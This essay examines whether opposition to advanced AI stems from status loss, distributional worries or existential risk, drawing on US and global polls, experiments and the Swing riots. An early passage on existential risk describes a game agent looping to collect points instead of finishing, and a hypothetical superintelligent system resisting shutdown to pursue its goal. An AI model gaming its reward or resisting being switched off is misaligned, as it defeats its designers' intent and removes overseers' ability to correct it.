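# What drives opposition to advanced AI: status, distribution or existential risk?

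## What is being opposed, by whom, and how strongly?

Opposition to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) ranges from wanting its developers to slow down to wanting them to stop. Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose systems and their expected successors, not everyday products such as a phone's spelling correction. Many opponents are thinking of superintelligence, a possible successor that would outperform humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In the United States, where most of the polling has been done, nearly two in three adults say that AI is developing too fast. Observers disagree about whether opposition comes from a fear of losing status, an expectation that the gains and losses will fall unfairly, or a belief that the technology could end human life.

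The organized part of the dispute began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to "pause giant AI experiments". Two months later, as Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) recounts, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2025 the institute went further, publishing a statement that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that by September 2026 leaders of the companies that build the most capable models were themselves calling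 for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, while President Trump was resisting one, arguing that China would gain an advantage.

Most of the people in that chronology are elites, meaning people with unusual influence over opinion or policy. They include politicians, AI executives and researchers, academics, writers and the leaders of professions. Elites are on both sides of the debate. Policymakers at the 2025 Paris AI summit moved away from existential risk, and Brookings, a Washington research institution, published its commentary partly to approve of that shift. A national poll of one or two thousand adults includes too few elites to measure their views, so the evidence has to come mostly from what they sign, publish and lobby for.

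According to the status explanation, people resist AI because it lowers the standing that their skills or position give them. A translator's income may hold up for now, for example, but years of training no longer set the translator apart if a machine does the work as well. People who offer this explanation often apply it to elites, and often as a criticism. When they say that a professor who warns of extinction is protecting their own status, they are accusing the professor of motivated reasoning, which means accepting arguments for their conclusions rather than their quality.

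The distributional explanation is that people resist AI because they expect income, jobs or power to move away from them, or towards someone they do not trust. Worry about jobs is common. When CBS News (2026) polled 2,064 American adults in May, 65% expected AI to decrease the number of jobs in the country and 18% expected it to increase them. Concern about power is less obvious, but someone with a safe job can still object to a handful of companies owning the most capable systems.

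The existential-risk explanation is that people resist AI because it could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The reasoning is that developers have to give a system a goal and can specify it badly. A Brookings commentary that treats the larger danger as distant gives the example of an agent trained to score points in a computer racing game, which went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing. That was harmless in a game, but a superintelligent system with a badly specified goal would have reason to stop people from switching it off, since it could not reach its goal while off, and it would probably succeed. In 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell separated this worry from the distributional one, arguing that the short-term concern is who controls AI and the long-term concern is whether anyone can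 control it.

A person can hold all three concerns at once, and can report a concern that doesn't affect what they want done. A driver is a concern that changes a person's position on AI. A search for drivers therefore has to start by specifying the position, because people use the word "opposition" for at least four different ones.

### Four attitudes under one word

People may dislike AI, in the sense of expecting more harm than good from it, without wanting anyone to do anything about it. They may want AI development to slow down, or to stop, either temporarily (a pause) or for good. They may also refuse to have a data center, where AI companies train and run their models, in their own town, a question that some American localities have put on the ballot. Only wanting a slowdown or a stop is opposition to advanced AI in the strict sense, though people regularly cite dislike and data-center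 refusal as evidence of it.

Opposition to data centers can grow without more people becoming pessimistic about AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, covers two surveys about four months apart, with 1,241 people answering both. Between February–March and June–July 2026, the share who opposed new data centers in their own area rose from 49% to 61%, while the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%. The drop in pessimism is small enough to be chance, but the rise in opposition to data centers is too large for that. So people do not seem to have turned against data centers because their opinion of AI fell.

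Frequent AI users and non-users show the same split, differing widely in how they feel about AI but little in whether they oppose a nearby data center. Among people who had used AI many times or almost daily in the past month, Annenberg Public Policy Center researchers found as many optimists as pessimists about its impact, 29% each. Among people who had not used it at all, pessimists outnumbered optimists 54% to 9%. Yet 60% of the frequent users opposed a data center nearby, compared with 64% of the non-users.

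Dislike of AI also doesn't stop people from using it, so whether they boycott it is a poor test of what they think. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share of Americans using AI tools to research topics rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026, while the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. In August 2026, Rutgers University researchers found that half of all Americans described themselves as worried about AI, as did 48% of those who use it every day (*Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*).

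### How many Americans dislike AI

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), by Max Roser, founder of the data website Our World in Data, is the most careful overview of general attitudes to AI. It compares five recent American surveys, all with probability samples, in which the pollster picks respondents at random. Roser excluded opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because they can give very inaccurate results. In one opt-in poll he cites, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center, a large nonpartisan pollster, put the same question to a random sample, 3% agreed.

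In all five surveys, more people were negative about AI than positive. The size of the gap varies a good deal, and much of that variation seems to come from the answer choices respondents were given. The figures below come from Quinnipiac, Annenberg, Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), and Pew's June 2026 survey, which Park (2026) reports in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

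| Survey | What respondents judged | Negative | Middle answer | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | AI's effect on their day-to-day lives | 55% | none offered | 34% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | AI's impact on the US over ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Gallup, May 2026 | Whether AI does more harm or more good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Park, for Pew, June 2026 | Feelings about AI's growing use in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |

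The remaining survey, which Ipsos ran for ABC News and *The Washington Post* in October 2026, shows a similar pattern: 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

When Quinnipiac's interviewers gave people no neutral option, a third answered positively. Where a neutral option exists, the positive share falls to 18% or 9%. The negative share falls less, and in Pew's survey it hardly falls at all. One reading is that many people with positive views of AI hold them weakly and choose "equal amounts of both" when they can, while a large share of those with negative views hold them firmly enough to give a negative answer either way. That is suggestive at best, because the four questions differ in more than the middle answer. A clean test would put one question to two random halves of the same sample and show the neutral option to only one half. Without such a test,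 Pew's ratio of more than five negative answers to each positive one deserves some caution, given that Quinnipiac's ratio is well under two to one. Negative answers clearly outnumber positive ones, but the size of the gap depends partly on the questionnaire.

Pew asks respondents whether they are more concerned than excited, so they have to weigh one feeling against the other. Quinnipiac University asked about the two separately and found that 80% were at least somewhat concerned and 35% were at least somewhat excited. Those shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% of Americans must be both. Pew's question is also about AI "in daily life", and a respondent may well have had a customer-service chatbot in mind. The answers are therefore weak evidence of how people feel about superintelligence, which worried the signatories of October 2025.

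Has dislike grown? Over five years it has, although nearly all the growth in Pew's series came in one step. The share of Americans more concerned than excited stood at 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then at 52% in 2023, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% ever since. The share more excited than concerned halved over the whole period, from 18% to 9%. The jump followed OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, when a great many people met a capable AI system for the first time. (As Roser notes, Pew's 2021 question spoke of "artificial intelligence computer programs" and came with a definition, so the earliest figure is not an exact match for the later ones.)

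Pew's figures levelled off after 2023, but other pollsters found different trends. In Gallup's polls, the share saying that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% by 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Quinnipiac's comparable share rose by 11 points in the year to March 2026, partly because fewer people declined to give an opinion. It would be rash to infer a general rise in opposition from Quinnipiac's result alone. Among young adults, however, Gallup and Pew both find that views of AI are becoming more negative. Gallup's "more harm" share among Americans aged 18 to 29 rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

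### Slower, paused or stopped

Survey questions about the pace of AI development come closer to measuring opposition itself. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel between 24 and 28 September 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% said AI in the United States is developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Fortune reports that 27% found the pace about right.

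Pew had asked nearly the same thing in February. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) the split is 63% too quickly, 19% about right and 2% too slowly, with 16% not sure. The two "too fast" figures are almost identical, even though 16% took the "not sure" option in Pew's survey and AP-NORC's three answers leave almost nobody over. It looks as if undecided people, when pressed, mostly settle on "about right" or "too slowly". The "too fast" group barely moves, which makes it one of the sturdier numbers in this whole body of polling. (Quinnipiac's March question, whether AI is moving faster than people *expected*, measures surprise and belongs elsewhere.)

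Still, people can say AI is moving "too fast" without supporting any particular remedy, and the figures change when pollsters offer remedies. In December 2025, a Fox News poll asked registered voters to choose between careful development to manage the risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 chose careful development. That is well above 64%, probably because the poll had no option for people content with the present pace, and few of them would say they want a rush.

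Majorities also back a pause when a pollster proposes one. In the summer of 2025, the polling firm Verasight asked 1,509 adults about a temporary pause on AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks, to last until stronger regulations are in place. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% were in favor, 16% were against and 17% were not sure. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until safety is proven, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development.

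Both results probably overstate support. The institute campaigns for the policy that its survey found popular. Verasight told respondents at the start of its question that "some experts" have proposed the idea, and mentioned no drawbacks, such as later medical advances or China taking the lead. People are more likely to favor a pause when it comes with an attractive condition and no stated drawback. However, both questions name advanced AI, unlike most questions about the general mood, so they at least measure views on the relevant technology.

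Most of these people do not seem to want AI stopped. The headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, on a poll from September 2026, is that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. This is compatible with the majorities for a pause. Verasight's pause ends when new rules arrive, so someone who wants AI to proceed under better rules can support it while opposing a stop. The Future of Life Institute's condition, proof of safety, is harder to meet and could turn a pause into something close to a ban, though it is not clear that respondents had this in mind. The polls show majorities for slowing down and for a conditional pause, but give no reason to think that a majority wants to abandon the technology.

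### Who objects, and how much it matters to them

The gap between the parties depends on which attitude the pollster measures. Concern about AI outweighs excitement for 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans, according to Pew figures that Roser cites. The gap is about three times as wide on pace, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans telling AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast. It falls in between on data centers, which 69% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans opposed in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey. Republicans are thus less likely to object, but more than half of them do on both pace and data centers. Asked which party would handle AI better, 23% of adults picked the Democrats and 21% the Republicans, Labow reports, while 39% said that neither could be trusted to do a good job.

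Younger adults are more pessimistic about AI than older ones. In Annenberg's summer survey, 47% of adults under 30 expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Women are more worried than men: 44% of women and 32% of men told Quinnipiac University that they were very concerned about AI. The share was nearly the same for people with a college degree (39%) and without one (38%). Unfamiliarity doesn't seem to explain the concern, since half of the people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. But self-rated knowledge is an imprecise measure, and the people who claimed to know a great deal were also the most likely to be very excited (12% against 3%), so perhaps they just feel more strongly in general.

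Nearly all of this describes Americans. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) covers a Pew survey of 37 countries and reports a mix of concern and excitement about AI, along with pessimism about jobs and economic inequality. Pessimism about jobs therefore extends beyond the United States, though the lopsided American mood may not.

Strong feelings about AI are mostly negative. In Quinnipiac's poll, 38% were very concerned and 6% were very excited. Rutgers researchers found that the share of Americans who say they are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Strong negative views are more common about data centers than about AI's overall impact. In Annenberg's summer survey, 21% expected AI's impact on the country to be very negative, while 44% strongly opposed new data centers in their area.

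Individual answers are less stable than the steady totals suggest. Annenberg researchers correlated each person's answers across the two surveys and found a correlation of 0.64 for AI's expected impact and 0.55 for data centers. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept exactly the same position relative to everyone else. Some of the inconsistency is ordinary noise in how people fill in questionnaires, but a fair number of respondents probably had no fixed view.

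Salience is how much an issue weighs with people when nobody prompts them, for instance when they vote. The figures above all come from prompted answers, and a person who wants AI to slow down may still vote on the price of groceries. The evidence of salience is strongest for data centers. Fortune reported in October 2026 that they had taken a prominent role in major political races ahead of the midterm elections.

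## How can the motives be told apart?

A common worry may do little to make people want AI slowed or stopped. In October 2026, Ipsos asked a random sample of Americans how much risk they saw of several harms from the growth of AI. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, while 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. The lower figure for extinction doesn't show that it is a weaker motive for opposing AI, because respondents were rating how likely each harm was, not saying what they want done about AI or why.

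| Share seeing a high risk of | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% | over half | over half | over half |
| The elimination of many jobs | 65% | over half | over half | over half |
| People losing the ability to make decisions without AI | 62% | 68% | 63% | 55% |
| More economic inequality | 54% | 66% | 57% | 36% |
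| Human extinction | 33% | 40% | 34% | 24% |

Researchers can look for motives in the reasons people give, differences between groups, experiments, and the sacrifices people make, but all of this evidence can mislead.

### The reasons people give

Asking people for their motives works only if they know their own reasons and will admit to them. Status motives are especially hard to detect this way, because hardly anyone will tell an interviewer that they want AI stopped because it makes their degree less impressive. The pollster also has to offer the reason as an answer. None of the five harms in the table concerns a person's standing, so these answers could not have revealed status as a motive even if it were the main one.

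The five harms also don't all fit clearly under one of the three explanations. Lost jobs and inequality belong to the distributional explanation, and extinction to the existential-risk one. Hacking, the most common worry of the five, doesn't clearly fit any of them. The fear that people will lose the ability to make their own decisions is also hard to classify, because it could mean a gradual loss of human control or just that people will get out of the habit of thinking. If either worry drives opposition, the usual three explanations leave out an important motive.

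A "high risk" can also mean different things for different harms. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might call that a low risk and still want AI halted because so much is at stake. Someone else might be certain that AI will eliminate many jobs but see no reason to stop it because they expect the economy to create new ones.

The same poll hints at whose losses people have in mind. It found that 57% of adults said AI was bad for society and 49% said it was bad for them personally, so at least 8% must think that AI harms society without harming them. Republicans were nearly split on society (47% bad, 51% good), but 57% said AI was good for them personally. Among Democrats, 63% said AI was bad for society and 55% said it was bad for them personally.

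This counts a little against a narrow version of the distributional explanation, in which people object only because they expect to lose out themselves. It doesn't count against the broader version, in which people can also object to other people's losses. Americans do seem to expect some of the harm to fall on others. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* notes that American workers are less likely than people worldwide to expect AI to replace them personally, even though many Americans expect it to hurt the job market. But in a June poll covered by Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026), 53% worried that AI could put them or someone they live with out of work.

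### Why a rarer worry can matter more

Suppose a pollster had also asked the October respondents whether they wanted AI development halted. The support rates in this example are invented, and only the shares holding each worry (65% for jobs and 33% for extinction) are real. The most that a worry can account for is roughly

share who hold the worry × (support among those who hold it − support among everyone else).

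Suppose 65% of people worry about jobs, and 62% of them support a halt, compared with 54% of everyone else. Worry about jobs then accounts for at most 0.65 × 8 = 5.2 percentage points of support. Overall support is 59.2%, and it would fall to 54% if those who worry about jobs supported a halt at the same rate as everyone else.

Now suppose that 80% of people who see a high risk of extinction back a halt, compared with 49% of everyone else. Overall support is still 59.2%, but the extinction worry accounts for up to 0.33 × 31 = 10.2 points. Without it, support would drop to 49%, short of a majority. In this example, the extinction worry has about twice the effect of the job worry on overall support, even though it is half as common.

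The calculation gives a maximum because it attributes the effects of every difference between people who have the worry and people who don't to the worry itself. (This holds only if, without the worry, the worried people would have been no less inclined than others to back a halt.) One such difference is that people with one worry often have others. The five shares in the table total 287%, so the average American saw a high risk of nearly three of the five harms. At least 38% must have seen a high risk of both hacking and job losses.

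The overlap between the two worries can change the result completely. The poll's totals are compatible with everyone who fears extinction also worrying about jobs. In that case, the 65% who worry about jobs consist of 33% who have both worries and 32% who worry about jobs alone. With 80% of the first group backing a halt, the invented rates add up only if about 43% of the second group do. That is lower than the 54% among people with neither worry, so the job worry would add no support for a halt by itself, and the apparent 5.2 points would come entirely from people who also fear extinction. A different overlap would give a different answer, so a researcher needs each person's full set of answers, not just the totals.

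Reverse causation is harder to deal with. A person who already wants AI halted, perhaps from dislike of the companies that build it, may agree that it carries almost any risk an interviewer mentions. Some of the gap between 80% and 49% would then exist because opposition led people to report fear. The extinction question is probably the most vulnerable to this, because respondents have no experience to check their answers against, whereas someone who has watched colleagues lose their jobs has at least some basis for judging the risk to employment. Interviewing the same people twice, as Annenberg's researchers did, helps to establish whether the worry or the position came first, but it doesn't rule out a third factor that causes both.

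### Differences between groups

If a motive is at work, the people with the most reason to feel it should be the most opposed. This is hard to test because most groups differ in several ways at once. ABC News reports that 65% of adults under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 59% of people in their thirties and 53% of those aged 40 and over. This fits the distributional explanation, since young adults have their careers ahead of them. But they also have more years of life to lose in a catastrophe, and people under 50 were more likely than older people to see a high risk of losing the ability to make decisions without AI (67% did).

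Party differences are no easier to interpret. The gap between Democrats and Republicans is 30 points on worry about inequality and 16 on worry about extinction. Democrats may dislike AI because of these fears. But people in both parties may instead be taking cues from politicians, given that President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". In that case, partisanship would shape both their worry and their position on AI, and the worry might not affect the position.

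A lack of difference between groups doesn't show that a motive is absent either. Similar majorities at every income level saw a high risk of rising inequality, and Reuters found that worry about jobs in the household was spread fairly evenly by age, gender and education. A worry that nearly everyone shares could be raising opposition by the same amount in every group. Similarly, if everyone in a town smoked, comparing the residents would not show that smoking causes lung cancer.

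Statistical models can compare many characteristics at once. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyzed a German telephone survey of 1,506 people from June 2023, when the European Union's AI law was still a proposal. It used a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable's probabilities depend directly only on the variables with arrows pointing to it. A computer searched for the arrows that best fitted the answers, then repeated the search on 2,000 resampled versions of the data to see which arrows kept appearing.

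The researchers measured how much one answer matters for another using the index Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y). It groups people by their answer X, averages Y within each group, and compares how much those averages vary with how much Y varies overall. By this measure, the fear that AI will become uncontrollable explained 87.7% of the variance in whether people thought the EU's rules were too strict, appropriate or not strict enough.

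The 87.7% seems to be this fear's share of what the network can predict about people's views of the rules, which leaves out most of the disagreement between individual Germans. In the paper's own tables, 48% of those who strongly agreed that AI would become uncontrollable thought the rules not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. By the formula above, the fear would account for only about 9% of the variance in who gives that answer.

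The results are very different for whether there should be legal requirements for AI at all. Views of the EU rules explained 32.9% of the variance, voting intention 13.4%, recent media exposure 12.3% and fear of uncontrollable AI 0.4%. The tables imply that about 91% of the most fearful people and about 88% of the least fearful support legal requirements. Because roughly 90% of people are in favor, there is hardly any variation to explain. The same fear can therefore look decisive or irrelevant, depending on which position a researcher asks about.

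Cremaschi and colleagues also fixed part of the causal order in advance. For example, they let voting intention influence attitudes to AI but not the reverse, so their model cannot be used to test whether attitudes to AI change votes. The index doesn't establish direction either, since views of the EU rules in turn explained 28.6% of the variance in the fear. About 77% of respondents had not heard of the EU rules, yet only 8% answered "don't know" when asked to judge them. I suspect many of those judgments express a general feeling about AI, which would help explain why they are associated with fear.

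### Worry across countries

Countries can also be compared, though more roughly. Extinction would kill people everywhere, so fear of it gives no obvious reason for one country to worry more than another, unless its people have heard more warnings. Expected losses of income or status should be greater where many people do office work that AI can take over, mostly in rich countries.

The largest recent comparison comes from Gallup, which surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 37 countries for Microsoft between April and July 2026. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighs concern overall, but that worry is high in Western countries. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West", because these are often wealthy countries where many people use AI every day. In the United States, 74% of people and 68% of daily users are worried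 about AI, according to *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (Begeek, 2026).

Lippert and colleagues at Pew similarly found concern especially widespread in high-income countries. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a 15-country survey by the polling firm Public First, in which people in advanced economies were generally the most pessimistic and especially worried about white-collar and entry-level jobs. The distributional explanation would predict this pattern.

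However, some of the richest countries in Asia do not fit this pattern. Singapore had the highest share of daily users in Gallup's survey, at 46%, and 77% of Singaporeans who knew of AI expected it to help their country. A 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries found that about half of adults were mainly concerned about AI in the United States, Italy, Australia and Brazil, which is much poorer than the others, but only 16% were in South Korea. Wealth and heavy use therefore can't be enough to produce worry, and the exposure of office jobs to AI probably can't be either, since Singapore has many office workers.

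Within countries, the relationship between use and worry is reversed. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that frequent AI users tend to trust it more and worry less. Worry in Western countries therefore doesn't show that using AI makes a person anxious. Gallup's senior scientist told Gault that the direction of cause is unknown even among individuals, because experience may make people comfortable with AI, or comfortable people may choose to use it.

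Gallup found that negative feelings outweighed positive ones in only three countries: the United States, Egypt and Palestine. General stress could be affecting the answers there, though the survey can't separate it from feelings about AI. Gault points out that Americans have also spent months hearing from industry insiders that AI could end all life. If those warnings account for the American mood, then the existential-risk explanation can also account for national differences, and comparing countries no longer distinguishes it from the distributional explanation.

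The answers are not perfectly comparable either. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, warn that a question that is easy to understand in one country may confuse people in another. Curiosity was by far the most common response in Gallup's survey and seems to count as positive, although a curious person may still want AI to slow down. Still, the gap between personal and national expectations also appears abroad. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that most people who knew of AI expected it to improve their own daily lives in 25 of the 37 countries, but most expected it to benefit their country in only 18.

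### Experiments

Experiments address reverse causation. A researcher can show a message about layoffs to a random half of the respondents and then ask everyone whether AI development should slow down. Because the readers were chosen at random, a difference between the two groups' answers that is too large to be luck must come from reading the message. Researchers have tested both messages about threats to people's jobs and warnings of extinction this way.

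Such an experiment measures the effect of a new message, which may be much smaller than the effect of the underlying worry. People who have been hearing about extinction for two years may not react to one more paragraph about it, even if that fear is the reason they want a halt. The message can also have effects the researcher didn't intend. A story about layoffs may increase anger at AI companies as well as fear for one's own job, and any change in a person's position might come only from the anger.

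There are few experiments to draw on. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that nearly 60% used surveys and 12.4% used survey experiments. Almost none of the empirical work covered artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). The largest group of studies covered AI in general, and most of the others covered particular fields or uses, such as healthcare or self-driving cars, so their findings may not apply to superintelligence.

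In a conjoint experiment, the researcher varies the features of a policy instead of the information respondents receive. Respondents see two imaginary proposals side by side and pick one. A computer sets each feature at random, so if people choose proposals with a certain feature more often, that feature must be the reason. Respondents never have to explain their choices, so the method is useful when they don't know their reasons or would rather not give them.

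For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States to compare proposals for governing AI in December 2025. Each person compared nine pairs, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Every proposal aimed either to make people safer from AI harms or to strengthen innovation. Its rules came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

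Safety beat innovation by about 56% to 44%, a 12-point gap roughly four times that for either of the other features. This gap understates the preference, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same objective, so it couldn't have decided the choice. Where the objectives differed, respondents must have chosen safety about 60% of the time. The preference was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and too small in China to rule out chance.

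People who saw AI as riskier, less predictable or more likely to affect them personally leaned further towards safety. Left–right ideology made no difference. This part of the study compares groups whose perceptions of risk were not randomly assigned, so it does not establish that those perceptions caused the preference for safety. It has the same problems of overlap and reverse causation as any other comparison between groups.

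The study does not separate these motives either. Its question about risk was whether AI is an opportunity or a risk "to human society", with no harm specified, and "safety against AI harms" could refer to losing a job or losing a war. Occupation had no significant association with support for regulating AI. Lundgren and Tallberg take this to suggest that worries about jobs are widely shared, but the result could also mean that those worries had little effect. People with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job favored safety somewhat less strongly than others. This does not fit well with the idea that comfortable professionals are the most eager to hold AI back, although few of them are elites in the sense of having unusual influence.

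### Behavior that costs something

People give up nothing by answering a survey, so they can report a fear that matters little to them. Their behavior is more informative when it requires giving up something they value, such as money, a career or a vote that could have gone to another cause. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from May and June 2026, 27% thought that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

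A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI among their top two issues, which leaves about 2% who did both. Roughly 7% of the voters who expect extinction ranked AI that high, compared with about 5% of the rest, and rounding could account for the difference. Either extinction feels less real to many people than grocery prices do, or they believe in it but don't think a vote could do anything about it. The second explanation is plausible because so many Americans trust neither party on AI.

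Actions that require sacrifice can also have a motive unrelated to advanced AI, as with votes against data centers. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% would support a new data center in their area. Support fell to 23% if it would add $5 a month to their energy bill and to 12% if it would add $50. When asked for their biggest concern as AI improves, 29% chose higher electricity costs, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses. A voter who rejects a data center over a $5 charge is making a kind of distributional complaint, but might not object to the same data center in another state.

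Whether people lose or gain by opposing AI also matters. An engineer who resigns from an AI company over safety gives up a large salary, whereas a politician who attacks AI may gain votes. People who make real sacrifices are unusual, so their motives may differ from those of the millions who only tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast.

People's behavior best reveals their motives when different motives would lead them to do different things. A union that wants only to protect its members' pay could drop its objections in return for guaranteed jobs, but someone who expects AI to kill everyone would have no reason to take that deal.

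## Do people oppose AI because they expect to lose from it?

If a union would drop its objections to AI in return for guaranteed jobs, its complaint is distributional and an employer could settle it. Distributional complaints are harder to settle when people expect AI to harm workers in general, widen the gap between rich and poor, or leave a handful of companies in control of the economy. These worries often go together, but they differ in who should object most and what would satisfy the objectors.

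| What people expect | Who should object most | What should satisfy them |
|---|---|---|
| Losing their own job or pay | Workers whose tasks AI can do, especially those with few other options | A guaranteed job, retraining or generous unemployment pay |
| Harm to workers in general | Anyone who expects widespread job losses, even if their own job is safe | The same measures, for whoever loses |
| More unequal incomes | People on low incomes, and people of any income who dislike inequality | Taxing the gains and sharing them out |
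| Ownership and power in few hands | People who distrust AI companies or the governments allied with them | Breaking up the companies, or giving the public a say over what they build |

Money is least likely to settle the complaint about power. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) argues that owners of capital have had a reason to accept public schooling and welfare because they have always needed large numbers of workers and soldiers. If AI and robots could do the work and the fighting, the owners would lose that reason, and they would have no incentive to support a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). Carvalho calls this scenario a tail risk, but anyone who takes it seriously has grounds to distrust a promise of future payments, because the people making the promise might later be able to break it without losing anything. His main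 remedy is competition policy, along with changes to political institutions.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

The "Captain Swing" riots in rural England are the best historical test of the simplest complaint, that a machine is taking away one's living. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, provided up to half of a farm laborer's winter income before machines took over the work. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, so farmers needed far fewer workers. The riots began in Kent in August 1830 and spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 incidents. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. They did so at the risk of their lives, and a special commission later passed 252 death sentences.

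Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, located threshing machines using advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and agricultural surveys, then compared 9,674 parishes. The probability of a riot was 13.6% in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes with at least one. This comparison could understate the machines' effect if farmers who feared unrest avoided buying them, or overstate it if something else about a parish both attracted machines and angered its laborers.

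To get around this, the two economists used soil type as what economists call an instrument. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so clay kept machines out of some parishes for reasons unrelated to the laborers' mood. The economists could then check whether riots followed the differences in machine use that came from the soil. Parishes with heavy soil resembled the others in poor relief, population density, occupations and earlier unrest. Using this method, they estimate that each extra recorded machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 more riots between 1830 and 1832. The simple comparison, with controls, gives 0.35 to 0.39.

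The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size. At 6.4 extra riots per recorded machine, the average parish's 0.062 recorded machines would account for about 0.40 riots, more than the 0.31 it actually had. The records also omitted most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had advertisements mentioning one. If machines went unrecorded at the same rate everywhere, each recorded machine represents about nine real ones, and the effect per real machine would be about 0.7 riots. That is still large, given that 86% of parishes had no riots.

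Laborers also seem to have objected less where they had other ways to earn a living. In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, the association between machines and riots was a third as strong as in the other half. The association was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which laborers used to keep animals. Both findings match what the distributional explanation predicts, but they are tentative because Caprettini and Voth could not use the soil method on half the parishes at a time. Lost prestige is an unlikely motive, since threshing was unskilled work.

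Voth doesn't attribute the riots to machines alone. In an interview with the American Economic Association, he compared them to a wildfire, where somebody will always throw a match and the puzzle is why the forest was dry. The harvest had been poor, and there was news of revolutions in France and Belgium. The laborers had also already lost much of their winter work, quickly and with no new skilled jobs in exchange, whereas most Americans who want AI slowed have not lost anything to it yet. The riots show that people will fight a technology that takes their living. Researchers have used experiments to test whether the mere prospect of such a loss has the same effect.

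### What people want after a warning about jobs

Political scientists have usually expected that exposure to a technology makes people feel at risk, which in turn makes them want the state to insure them. Baobao Zhang, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found little sign of the second step. In three studies, which Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) describes, Zhang told Americans about the threat that automation posed to jobs. They did not change their views on trade or immigration, or become more supportive of retraining programs. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, note that the information changed people's beliefs about the risks of automation but not the policies they wanted.

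People who lose out to machines may blame something else. *Misattributed blame*, a study of attitudes to globalization, argues that economic losers often mistake the source of their troubles, so American workers threatened by automation turn against trade and immigrants. If so, polls about AI would miss some of the resentment that technology causes.

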